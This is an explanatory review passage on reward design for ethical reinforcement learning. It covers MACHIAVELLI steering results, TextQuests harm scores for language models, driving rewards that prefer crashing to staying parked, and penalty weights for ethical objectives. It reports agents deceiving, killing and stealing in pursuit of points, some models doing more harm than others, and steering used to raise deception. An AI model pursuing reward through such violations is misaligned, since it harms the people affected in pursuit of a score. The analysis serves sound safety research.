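The conscience and GALAD both shape the agent while it learns. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a designer can correct an agent that has already learned to pursue points. It uses MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player chooses from a list of actions in each scene, and labels mark the actions that involve deception, killing, theft and other violations, or the pursuit of power. The researchers chose ten of the test games that together cover these violations well, and trained a Q-learning agent on each game's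 points.

To steer the agent, they trained a separate classifier for each type of violation. It scores the available actions, and the program converts the scores into probabilities that are high for actions unlikely to involve the violation. The agent then chooses from a mixture:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

The parameter α sets how far the classifier overrides the agent's learned play, from not at all at 0 to completely at 1. Each steered agent is steered away from one type of violation, and the agents' total violations are then averaged.

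In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and violations are scaled so that a random player has 100. The "conscience in training" is an agent from the original MACHIAVELLI study, trained with a ban similar to the one in the text adventures.

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 |
| Task reward only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Conscience in training | 27.7 | 106 |
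| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |

Here reward training made the agent behave worse than a random player, with 62% more violations. Steering at half strength brought violations back down to the random player's level, but the agent lost almost half its points, which was 80% of its lead over the random player. Using the conscience in training removed nearly as many violations and lowered the agent's score by only 7%. Mujtaba and colleagues present their method, steering, as better aligned than the earlier one, and at half strength and above the steered agent does commit slightly fewer violations. But at α = 0.2 it commits as many violations as the agent trained with the conscience and scores 8 points less. The argument for steering is that the designer doesn't have to retrain the agent every time the values change.

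The formula suggests why steering worsens the agent's play so much. For example, an agent might have learned to pick the best of three innocent actions 90% of the time. The classifier gives each action a probability of one third, since all three are innocent. Steering at half strength lowers the agent's chance of picking the best action to 62%, so it plays worse even though there was nothing to correct. The ban with a threshold doesn't change the agent's choices in such a scene unless the detector wrongly flags an action.

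Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the agent towards violations, which provides a check on this explanation. If good conduct itself caused most of the loss in points, steering towards violations should have lowered the score far less. At α = 0.2, the agent scored 19.2 points when steered away from violations and 19.3 when steered towards them. At α = 0.8, it scored 13.0 and 14.4. Almost all of the loss therefore came from interfering with what the agent had learned, and perhaps a point or so came from good conduct itself.

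These averages come from ten very different games. The reward-trained agent's trespassing score, for instance, has a mean of 197 and a standard deviation of 325. The reductions in trespassing, stealing and spying were not statistically significant.

Mujtaba and colleagues also compared their agents with LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model from 2023 that had no training in the games. They chose it because anyone can rerun it, whereas the original MACHIAVELLI study used GPT-4. LLaMA scored 12.8 points, hardly more than a random player. Telling it to be a good and moral person lowered its violations from 104 to 97 and its points to 12.4. The paper claims to outperform general-purpose language models on ethics, but this claim is based on a model that could barely play, so the comparison is little evidence of how many points a capable model would lose by behaving ethically.

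### Some violations are easier to prevent than others

The totals don't show the large differences between types of violation. In the next table, each steered figure is for the agent steered away from that type.

| Violation | Task reward only | Conscience in training | Steered, α = 0.5 | Steered, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intending harm | 172 | 114 | 75 | 47 |
| Deception | 142 | 98 | 79 | 65 |
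| Stealing | 134 | 105 | 93 | 71 |
| Killing | 162 | 102 | 101 | 50 |
| Unfairness | 172 | 121 | 100 | 90 |

Steering looks better than it did in the totals if a designer cares about one kind of wrongdoing above all. Deception fell well below the random level even at half strength. Killing was still at about the random level at half strength, but it fell to 74 at α = 0.8. For physical harm at half strength, the paper reports 85 in one table and 104 in another.

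Unfairness was the hardest violation to reduce, and its classifier was the least accurate, at 67%. The classifiers averaged 89%, but when violations are rare, a classifier can be accurate even if most of its alarms are false. About 100 of nearly 20,000 choices were examples of killing, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. The published figures imply that about one in nine alarms was correct for killing, and about one in 75 for unfairness. Mujtaba and colleagues accepted this because they considered a missed violation worse than a false alarm.

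Reducing one kind of violation could also increase another. Agents that killed and injured less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to killing in these games. Most people would welcome that exchange, but it leaves a simple count of violations unchanged. This helps explain how full-strength steering could halve a targeted violation while total violations stayed at 95.

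Whoever runs the agent can also use steering to undo the effect of a conscience used in training. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the agent trained with a conscience towards deception at α = 0.8, its deception score rose from 98 to 162, higher than that of the agent trained without one.

### Stronger players

The main weakness of the Jiminy Cricket results was that the agents saw so little of the games. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested much stronger players on the same collection of Infocom games. These were general-purpose language models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4, with no special training in the games. They had up to 500 moves and could return to any earlier position. *TextQuests* measured progress by essential puzzles and milestones instead of points, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those from 2021.

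GPT-5 got through 37.8% of the average game unaided and 70.0% with Infocom's official hint booklets. While its progress nearly doubled, its harm score, which again adds up degrees of harm, rose by about a quarter, from 17.2 to 21.8.

Phan and colleagues did not ban any actions, so they did not measure what a conscience would cost such a player. They did find that models with similar progress could behave very differently. These are the results with the hint booklets:

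| Model | Progress | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68.0% | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 61.4% | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6% | 25.6 |
| o3 | 60.4% | 17.2 |

Grok 4 did almost twice as much harm as o3 to get equally far. Luck may explain part of the gap, because each model played each game only once in each mode. But both models also made about 31% progress without hints, and Grok 4's harm score was again much higher (30.4 against 18.7). A good deal of the harm therefore seems avoidable, even for a player that gets through most of a game.

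Stronger models do not automatically behave better, though. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a public dashboard of such tests, on which Gemini 3 Pro led the capability rankings but came ninth on an index of risky behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 was second on capability and had the lowest risk score. MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from *TextQuests* are two of the index's six tests. Some of the others have nothing to do with games, such as one on answering dangerous questions about viruses.

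## How much danger do the rewards for driving accept?

A designer can tolerate a little harm in a text adventure because it hurts nobody, but every trip by a driving system carries some risk of a crash. The sizes of the reward for driving and the penalty for crashing determine how much risk is worth taking. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines published reward functions and calculates how much risk each one makes worth taking.

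The researchers, most of them at the engineering company Bosch, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a run. For the other nine, the researchers had to write to the authors.

### A crash or a parked car

A simple test of a driving reward function compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, so a sound reward function should give it the higher return.

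This comparison was possible for nine of the ten papers. In the tenth, a collision appears to be impossible. Knox and colleagues estimated speeds and distances where necessary, usually assuming a 1 km route if a paper gave no length, and they added up the rewards without discounting.

| Task and year | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
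| City driving, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing a junction, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway, 2019 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| City driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City driving from camera images, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

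Seven of the nine reward functions rate the crash above the parked car. Only those for the junction and the crowd get the order right. One of the seven belongs to a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards. (For the crash in the crowd, their appendix prints −515.71. The reward formula gives about −2,342, which is also the value that leads to their published result.)

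The seven fail for much the same reason. They reward the car at every step, mostly for speed or progress, and the penalty for a crash is small by comparison. The racing-game reward has no crash penalty. The roundabout reward, by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, gives 5 points for each tenth of a second at the best speed and subtracts 10 points for a collision, so the car regains the lost points in about a fifth of a second. The 2017 reward comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so driving a fiftieth of a millimetre offsets the penalty.

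A crash reduces the car's total reward by more than the penalty, because it ends the run and the car loses any further reward from the rest of the route. So an agent that can reach its destination safely still does better by not crashing. But if it has to choose between taking a risk and staying put, setting out scores higher under these seven rewards, even if a crash halfway is certain. Discounting would not fix this, because it shrinks the penalty at the end of the drive more than the rewards before it.

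### From returns to kilometres per collision

The other two reward functions needed a finer test, because real trips seldom end in a certain crash. Suppose a car arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Its indifference point is the value of p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(crash)]

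If the car's real chance of arriving is higher than this, the reward function favours driving.

In the junction reward by Isele and colleagues, for example, the car loses 0.01 points at every 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes four seconds, or 20 steps, and that a car that stays parked reaches the 20-second time limit.

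- Arrive: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- Stay parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1
- Crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

The indifference point is a crash-free crossing probability of (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835. Driving has the higher expected reward as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six.

To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted it into a distance:

km per collision = [p / (1 − p) + 0.5] × length of the route in km

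The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips for each crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip that ends in the crash. At the junction, there are about five successful crossings per crash. With a route of 20 metres, the reward function therefore favours driving even if the car has a collision every 110 metres.

Cai and colleagues' reward for driving through a crowd was the strictest of the nine. Its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, so the penalty for hitting somebody at 5 metres per second is 25,500 points. Its indifference point is 0.962, which allows one crash in 26 trips, or one per 1.02 km on a 40-metre route.

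Knox and colleagues compared these distances with a rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. They took the distance that drivers of that age cover per police-reported crash and divided it by 37, the estimated factor by which driving over the legal alcohol limit raises the risk of a crash. None of the nine reward functions required the car to drive more safely than this teenager, and even the strictest would favour a car that crashes 2,000 times as often.

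The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two stricter rewards. Both tasks take place entirely at junctions or in tight, crowded spaces, where there are probably more collisions per kilometre than on a whole journey. The police also never hear about many minor collisions. However, these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

The result also depends on details that have little to do with safety, such as the time limit. Isele and colleagues gave the car 60 seconds instead of 20 at junctions where it couldn't see all the traffic. The car loses points for every second it waits, so staying parked then loses it 3 points instead of 1. If nothing else changes, the indifference point drops from 0.835 to 0.651, and driving scores better than staying parked until about one crossing in three ends in a crash. The longer limit therefore makes the reward function more tolerant of crashes,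 even though it sounds more cautious.

A car at a junction constantly faces a smaller version of the same choice, between going now and waiting for a better gap. Under this reward, each second of waiting lowers the return by 0.05, while a crash lowers it by 10.9 compared with a successful crossing. Even if waiting one second would make the crossing safe, going immediately has the higher expected return when the risk of a crash is below 0.05 / 10.9, or about 1 in 220, a risk few human drivers would take to save a second.

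### Rewards for a style of driving

Reward shaping makes these sums harder to interpret. Knox and colleagues treat a term as shaping if it rewards a way of driving rather than an outcome somebody wants. They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping and four did not, and the other two were debatable. The shaping terms rewarded cars for overtaking or keeping their distance from other vehicles, and penalised them for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. One term penalised the car for having its turn signal on.

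Most of these hints are sensible in ordinary traffic, but each can discourage good driving in some situation. For example, a penalty for changing lanes lowers a car's reward for moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues argue that a reward for saving fuel differs from one for staying in one lane because fuel is a real cost. The fuel reward could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but if the designer weights it correctly, avoiding a collision will far outweigh the fuel used. Staying in one lane has no value of its own, so a car that gives up safety for it gains nothing useful.

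Shaping rewards can also help offset the penalty for a crash. The motorway reward by Min and colleagues gives half a point for overtaking a vehicle, and subtracts a quarter of a point for changing lanes and 10 points for a collision. If every overtaking manoeuvre needs one lane change, 40 of them offset a collision, before counting the reward for speed.

Potential-based shaping, described earlier, does not change which policy is best. Eight of the ten closely examined papers used shaping, but none of them separated it from the true reward or guaranteed that it left the best policy unchanged. Only two of the eight acknowledged using shaping, and five did not report the returns their cars achieved. When a trained car crashed often, readers could not easily tell whether the algorithm had failed to maximise the reward or had maximised a reward that favoured crashing.

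### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had set the weights by trial and error rather than from an estimate of how bad a crash is. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car with it, watched how it drove, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied.

This tuning process tends to catch gross failures, which may explain why Knox and colleagues found no driving equivalent of the boat that circled a lagoon for points. But the designers settle on a penalty because it let a particular algorithm learn to drive in a particular simulator. Another algorithm, a longer training run or a different town may produce different behaviour. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward suits the one the designers tuned it with.

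Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may use it to adjust shaping terms kept separate from the true reward. They may also change the true reward if watching the car teaches them something about what they want, for example that passengers dislike late braking.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the practice directly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. The true measure of success is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 for anything else, and an agent can struggle to learn from it. They report that experts therefore often use trial and error to find a replacement reward that gives more frequent feedback. In a controlled study that imitated how experts usually work, the researchers found evidence of overfitting, meaning that designers had fitted the reward too closely to their test conditions.

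They also found that experts tend to judge each action in each state separately, by how good or bad it is compared with the others. This leads to mistakes because the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over the whole run. For example, the roundabout reward gives −10 for a collision and +5 for a step of good driving. Those values may seem reasonable for a single moment, but the car takes ten steps every second, so a fifth of a second of good driving is enough to offset the penalty for a collision.

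One alternative is to express every outcome in money. Knox and colleagues point out that governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. If a ride is worth $10 and death is the only danger, driving is the better choice as long as fewer than about one ride in 1.2 million ends in a death. People can see that price and argue about it, which is difficult with a weight that somebody chose because the car seemed to drive well.

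### How researchers write driving rewards now

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) examines around 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator. More than 80% of the studies rely on model-free methods, in which the agent learns from experience without a model that predicts what will happen next. The reward formulas vary, but they are generally meant to balance safety, comfort and efficiency. The review lists sparse rewards and the lack of safety guarantees among the problems still unsolved.

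Some papers from 2026 have moved away from the plain weighted sum. *Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026), a study from the truck maker TRATON and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, multiplies progress by six factors: staying on the drivable area, position in the lane, direction, speed, time to collision and comfort. Most of the factors range from 0.1 to 1, and comfort from 0.5 to 1. Separate penalties apply when the car comes close to leaving the road or hitting something.

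Multiplying the factors makes it harder for a car to make up for dangerous driving by going faster. Suppose a car makes full progress, worth 1, but follows another vehicle so closely that its time-to-collision factor falls to 0.1. It earns at most 0.1 for that step. A car that makes half as much progress at a safe distance earns 0.5.

Selim and colleagues evaluate driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, the whole stretch scores −5, however much progress the car made, and the car gets no credit for anything that might have followed. But earlier stretches keep their rewards. If a step at the speed limit is worth 1 point, a perfect stretch scores about 27.5 with the paper's discount factor of 0.99. A car that drives one perfect stretch and crashes in the next would have a return of about 24, compared with zero for a parked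 car.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, use a condition instead of a set of factors. Their system, from the carmaker Chery, first learns from a standard planning score R that combines safety, progress and comfort. In a later stage of training, the reward for the car's path becomes

R + EP × (2 − EP)

but only if the path passes every check on collisions, road boundaries, time to collision and comfort. EP is progress on a scale from 0 to 1, so half of the possible progress brings a bonus of 0.75 and full progress brings 1. A path that fails any check gets no bonus. On 12,146 test scenes, CARE-Drive made more progress than AutoVLA, another driving model, but scored lower on avoiding collisions and on time to collision. The two models differ in many other ways, so the bonus is not necessarily the reason.

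*CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study with the carmaker XPENG, uses the simplest reward of the four. A trip scores −1 if there is a collision, and otherwise is scored on its progress relative to an expert driver's, up to a maximum of 1. Guo and colleagues left out everything else because too many signals complicate training. They kept progress because it conflicts with safety more than most other aims do, and without a reward for it, the car might avoid collisions by hardly moving.

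### Two rewards from 2026 under the same test

The reward in *CorrectionPlanner* passes the idle-or-crash test. A parked car scores 0 and a crash scores −1 wherever it happens, because the car loses the credit for its earlier progress. This corrects the flaw that Knox and colleagues found in seven of the nine older rewards. The indifference point, however, is

p = (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5

Driving therefore beats standing still until one trip in two ends in a crash.

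Hu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter reward. The study comes from Nanjing University and the company Yinwang Intelligent Technology. A collision costs 3.5 points, reaching the goal earns 0.5, and each step off the road costs 0.75. If a parked car scores 0, the indifference point is

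p = (0 + 3.5) / (0.5 + 3.5) = 0.875

Driving earns more reward than not driving as long as fewer than one in eight trips ends in a crash. This calculation leaves out the other shaping terms in GPUDrive, the simulator in which the car trains, and they could raise or lower that threshold.

For 1 km routes, the default length in the 2021 study, these indifference points correspond to one collision per 1.5 km for Guo and colleagues' reward and one per 7.5 km for Hu and colleagues' reward. Shorter routes would reduce both distances in proportion. A drunk teenager has roughly one collision per 2,000 km. Per trip, both rewards tolerate more crashes than the 2019 reward for driving through a crowd, which allowed one crash in 26 trips.

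In the second reward, the penalty for five steps off the road is 3.75 points, which is more than the penalty for a collision. As a side effect, a car that can avoid hitting another vehicle only by driving on the verge for five steps scores higher if it collides.

An indifference point describes the reward function and doesn't predict how often the trained car will crash. The system Hu and colleagues trained scored 96.7 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions in the harder of two sets of test scenes, which is much better than seven successes in eight. Their main contribution is a method that makes training scenes more dangerous where the current policy is weak. They report that a standard algorithm with the same reward scored only 85.7 in the same scenes, but its results match those of another team's system in a second table on all six measures. One of the two sets of results may be a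 copying error, so the comparison needs confirmation. If it holds, it suggests that the choice of training scenes matters a great deal.

Other parts of a system can also make it safer than its reward requires. Guo and colleagues' planner uses a separate network to predict whether a proposed movement will soon cause a collision, and replaces movements that fail this check. Its collision rate in one simulator was more than 20% lower than that of other learned planners. Selim and colleagues train their system on recorded drives and penalise it for driving in ways unlike those in the recordings, which limits how far it can exploit a gap in the reward.

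### Cars on the road

The results for both rewards tested above come from simulated driving. Hu and colleagues train their policy in the GPUDrive simulator, and Guo and colleagues train theirs in a learned model of traffic. Selim and colleagues also tried their policy on a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track, but they present this as qualitative evidence that the system can work outside simulation.

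Vehicle companies contributed to these research papers, but the papers do not show what reward functions, if any, those companies use in the vehicles they sell, or what robotaxi operators use. Knox and colleagues write that in 2021 California required companies testing automated vehicles to file a report on every collision and to report how far their cars drove per disengagement, which is when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over.

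Such records help in judging how well a car drives, but a cautious safety driver who takes over early worsens the disengagement figure while preventing collisions. Nor can anyone infer the reward function from them, because a low collision rate could come from a strict reward, a separate safety system or a careful safety driver. To apply the indifference test, an outsider would need the reward function itself, the time limits and the conditions that end a run.

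### The case for lenient penalties

Designers have a practical reason to hesitate over the obvious remedy, a heavier collision penalty. A beginner crashes often, so a heavy penalty may teach it not to drive at all. If Isele and colleagues had set their penalty at 1,000 points instead of 10, driving would be worthwhile only when fewer than about one crossing in 560 ended in a crash. An agent that had improved to one crash in 100 would still get a higher return by standing still, which would give it no practice.

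Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they don't think it justifies a lenient reward. The true reward defines the task, so it should not depend on how well the current learner drives. A fixed lenient penalty also works poorly for training, because the right amount of leniency changes as the car improves. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well or using carefully designed shaping, such as a collision penalty that starts low and rises to its true value during training.

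The argument for leniency is weaker for some of the newer systems. Guo et al. and Selim et al. first train their policies to imitate recorded driving, so reinforcement learning starts with a car that can already handle ordinary traffic. A heavier penalty should be less likely to stop such a car from driving, though the car might still drive too slowly, as Guo et al. feared.

Knox and colleagues did not test their answer. They left it to future work to show that a car can learn from a reward function with a realistic tolerance for risk.

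## How heavy must a penalty be?

An indifference point gives how much risk is worth taking for the agent under a known penalty. A designer who is still choosing the penalty has to start from the risk and work out how large a penalty would outweigh the agent's gain.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a robot courier can cut through a crowded waiting room instead of driving around it. The short cut adds g to its return. It injures somebody with probability p, a detector registers the injury with probability q, and the penalty P arrives d steps later. The short cut changes the expected return by g − p × q × γᵈ × P, so the courier avoids it only if

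p × q × γᵈ × P > g

Say the short cut gains 3 points and injures somebody 2% of the time. The penalty then has to exceed these amounts:

| Detection and delay | Calculation | Minimum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Every injury detected, no delay | 3 / 0.02 | 150 |
| Half of injuries detected, no delay | 3 / (0.02 × 0.5) | 300 |
| Half detected, 20 steps' delay, γ = 0.95 | 3 / (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.95²⁰) | about 837 |

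The table applies to a courier that carries on after an injury. If the injury ends the run, the courier also loses its reward for arriving, so a smaller penalty is enough.

A designer can use the same formula to correct for a weak detector. If an injury is as bad as losing 150 points, the penalty should be 150 / (q × γᵈ), or about 837 in the worst case above. This correction works only if detection is equally good everywhere. If the detector registers 90% of injuries in the corridor and 10% in the storeroom, an injury in the storeroom lowers the expected return by only a ninth as much as one in the corridor, so the courier gets a higher expected return by taking its risks in the storeroom.

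False alarms raise the required penalty too. If the detector wrongly reports an injury on a fraction f of harmless trips, whichever route the courier takes, then q − f replaces q in the condition. With half of injuries detected, no delay and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the minimum rises only from 300 to 306. But the courier loses about 3 points per trip to false alarms even on the safe route, so a low-value delivery could stop being worth attempting.

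One penalty usually has to cover many different acts. Squeezing past a bed might gain the courier 1 point at a 0.1% risk of injury. Deterring that act takes a penalty above 1,000 points, even though it is much safer than the short cut. To deter every risky act, the penalty has to exceed the highest ratio of gain to expected harm among them. That ratio is hard to find by hand because the gain from an act depends on everything the courier does afterwards.

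### Computing the smallest sufficient weight

For small environments, an algorithm can find how heavy the penalty must be. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, start with two separate rewards. The individual reward, R₀, is the task reward. The ethical reward, Rᵥ, comes from a moral value that the designer writes as a set of norms and a scale of praise and blame from −1 to 1. Each broken norm earns −1, and a praiseworthy act earns its score on the scale. Any other act earns zero, even if it is blameworthy but permitted.

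A policy is ethical if it never breaks a norm and collects as much reward for praiseworthy acts as any policy can. The reference policy is the ethical policy with the highest task return. The agent will train on a single reward, R₀ + w × Rᵥ, and the algorithm looks for the smallest weight w above which every optimal policy is as good as the reference in both ethics and task return.

It first computes the convex hull, which contains every policy that is optimal for at least one positive weight. The reference policy is the one on the hull with the highest ethical return. The algorithm compares it with the runner-up in ethical return:

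w > (V₀′ − V₀\*) / (Vᵥ\* − Vᵥ′)

V₀ and Vᵥ are the task return and the ethical return. The star marks the reference policy and the prime marks the runner-up. The formula applies the deterrence condition to whole policies. The numerator is the task return the agent gains by being less ethical, and the denominator is the ethical return it gives up. If the weight is high enough for the reference policy to beat the runner-up, the reference policy also beats every other policy on the hull.

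### The public civility game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate this in a small grid world. An agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path, and another agent is walking beside it. The learner can push the garbage aside, which may hit the other agent, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. Reaching the goal earns 20 points and every other step loses 1. Hitting the other agent has an ethical reward of −1, and binning the garbage has an ethical reward of 1. The hull contains three policies:

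| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: push the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hit the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical: always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

At a weight of 6, for example, the three policies score 1.67, 2.15 and 2.03, so the agent stops hitting its neighbour but doesn't always use the bin. The policy that both obeys the norm and does the praiseworthy thing scores highest only when the weight is above 7.

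The returns match a discount factor of 0.7, the value Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use for training. With that factor, a task return of 4.67 means reaching the goal at step 4, and 0.59 means reaching it at step 6. The regimented agent's returns match an agent that arrives at step 5 without binning the garbage on half of its runs, and at step 6 after binning it on the other half. On the runs where it skips the bin, using it would lower the task return by 1.68. The reward for binning arrives at step 5, when each point is worth 0.24 after discounting, so it would take a reward of 1.68 / 0.24 = 7 points to offset that loss.

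Discounting therefore accounts for much of the weight the penalty needs. With a discount factor of 0.95, a weight of only about 2.5 would be enough for the same three policies.

The weight also depends on the units of the ethical reward. For the 2021 version of the method, *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, used ethical rewards of 10 and −10 in the same game and found thresholds of 0.52 and 0.7. The product of weight and reward is the same in both versions, so the penalty for a hit must still exceed 7 points.

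The 2022 paper gives the training weight as 0.71, but its ethical rewards of 1 and −1 require a weight of 7.1. The lower figure appears to come from the earlier version, which used a different scale. With the 2022 rewards, a weight of 0.71 would make the unethical policy the best one. The agent reportedly learned to use the bin within 1,500 episodes, which fits a weight of 7.1.

### What the guarantee depends on

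The 2021 paper proves that a sufficient weight exists if an ethical policy exists. Each unethical deterministic policy earns less ethical reward than an ethical policy in at least one state, so a large enough weight makes it suboptimal. A finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies, so the largest of these weights rules out all the unethical ones.

The theorem takes the ethical reward as given. If the designer forgets a norm, the algorithm will find the correct weight for an incomplete reward. In the civility game, leaving garbage on the pavement breaks no norm, and the designer has to decide whether it should.

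The condition that an ethical policy exists is strict, because such a policy must both avoid all violations and earn the most praise possible. Suppose delivering medicine is praiseworthy, but every trip risks hitting a patient, which a norm forbids. The courier can avoid all violations by staying in the pharmacy or earn the most praise by making deliveries, but no policy does both, so the theorem doesn't apply. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also set aside moral dilemmas, in which norms conflict.

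To compute the hull, the algorithm needs a model of the environment, including how likely each action is to lead to each state. The weight required also depends on which states the designer considers. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied the algorithm to an agent that has a task to do, must not push people and should rescue those in danger. A weight of 0.53 was enough for the agent to behave ethically when every run began in the usual starting state, but the weight had to be 3.56 for it to do so from any state. A designer who tests a penalty only on ordinary runs could miss the situation where misconduct would gain the agent the most reward.

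Finally, the agent has to find the optimal policy, and the smallest weight makes this harder. At a weight of 7.1, the ethical policy scores 2.29 in the civility game and the regimented policy scores 2.28. At a weight of 10, the gap would be 0.36. With enough training, Q-learning can find the better policy in a tiny grid even when the scores are this close at 7.1, but a less exact learner could easily settle on the wrong one.

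### An approximate version for several agents

These requirements rule out most realistic environments. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumptions that agents see everything and learn optimally, and applies the idea to a game with more than 10⁶⁴ states. Without those assumptions, the theorem no longer applies. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, say that their approximate method has no theoretical guarantee of producing ethical behaviour. The method relies instead on a search procedure and a test of the result.

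*Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, describes five agents that gather apples and need 40 each to survive. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick up an apple, and inefficient ones in 15%. An agent earns 1 point per apple, and loses 1 for every step it spends below the survival threshold and for every apple it donates to a shared box. When an agent has enough apples, the ethical reward is 0.7 for donating and −1 for taking from the box.

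The researchers first trained a reference policy with an algorithm that puts the ethical reward ahead of the task reward. They then searched for the weight between 0 and 10 by repeatedly halving the interval. At each step, they trained the agents with the middle weight and checked whether the agents' total ethical return came within 4 points of the reference policy's. If it did, they tried a lower weight, and if not, a higher one. They stopped once the interval was narrower than 0.2. With four efficient agents, they tried 5, 2.5, 1.25, 1.875 and 1.56 before ending at 1.72. With two efficient agents, they ended at 2.5.

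The agents learned to share. In new training runs with these weights, all five survived 100% of the time in the group with two efficient agents and 98% of the time in the group with four. Without the ethical reward, the figures were 10% and 66%. In their search, the researchers also tested a weight of 5, which lowered the agents' task return and improved their ethical return only slightly. They give this as a reason to keep the weight low, and add elsewhere that a large weight can make training unstable.

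However, a policy counts as "ethical" here if its ethical return is within 4 points of a reference policy's, and the reference is itself approximate. Four points is about 10% of the reference's total ethical return in one group and 14% in the other. In the group with four efficient agents, the one inefficient agent had a task return of −18.1, compared with −7.9 under the reference policy, probably because it spent longer below the survival threshold. The other agents donated enough to pass the test, but the ethical reward counts donations and doesn't measure how soon help arrives.

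### Values set by hand

Most designers choose a number and observe the resulting behavior, as the driving researchers did. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), for instance, sets the penalty for a violation at 10 in each of its dilemmas. Trying many weights is better than trying one, but according to the paper, it finds only policies on the convex hull.

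Suppose the courier can take three routes. The fastest earns 10 more points per trip than the slowest and injures 10 people per 1,000 trips. A middle route earns 4 more points than the slowest and injures 5 people per 1,000 trips, and the slowest injures nobody. The middle route beats the fastest only if the penalty per injury is above 1,200, and beats the slowest only if it is below 800. No penalty meets both conditions, so a designer who wants the courier to take the middle route can't achieve that by adjusting the penalty.

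Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, object that hand-set numbers rest on a programmer's intuition. A programmer who deducts 10 points for each minute a medical drone is late, for example, has no clear reason to choose 10 over 50. They propose taking the values from mathematical models that specialists in the field already use. They argue that because an ecologist deciding whether to cull an invasive species consults a model of the ecosystem, a drone whose decisions affect wildlife should learn from one too.

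One of their models gives the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest when a defibrillator arrives after t minutes:

survival = 0.549 × t^(−0.584)

A delay from one minute to two lowers the chance of survival by 18 percentage points, while a delay from nine minutes to ten lowers it by about 1. A flat penalty per minute would penalize both delays equally.

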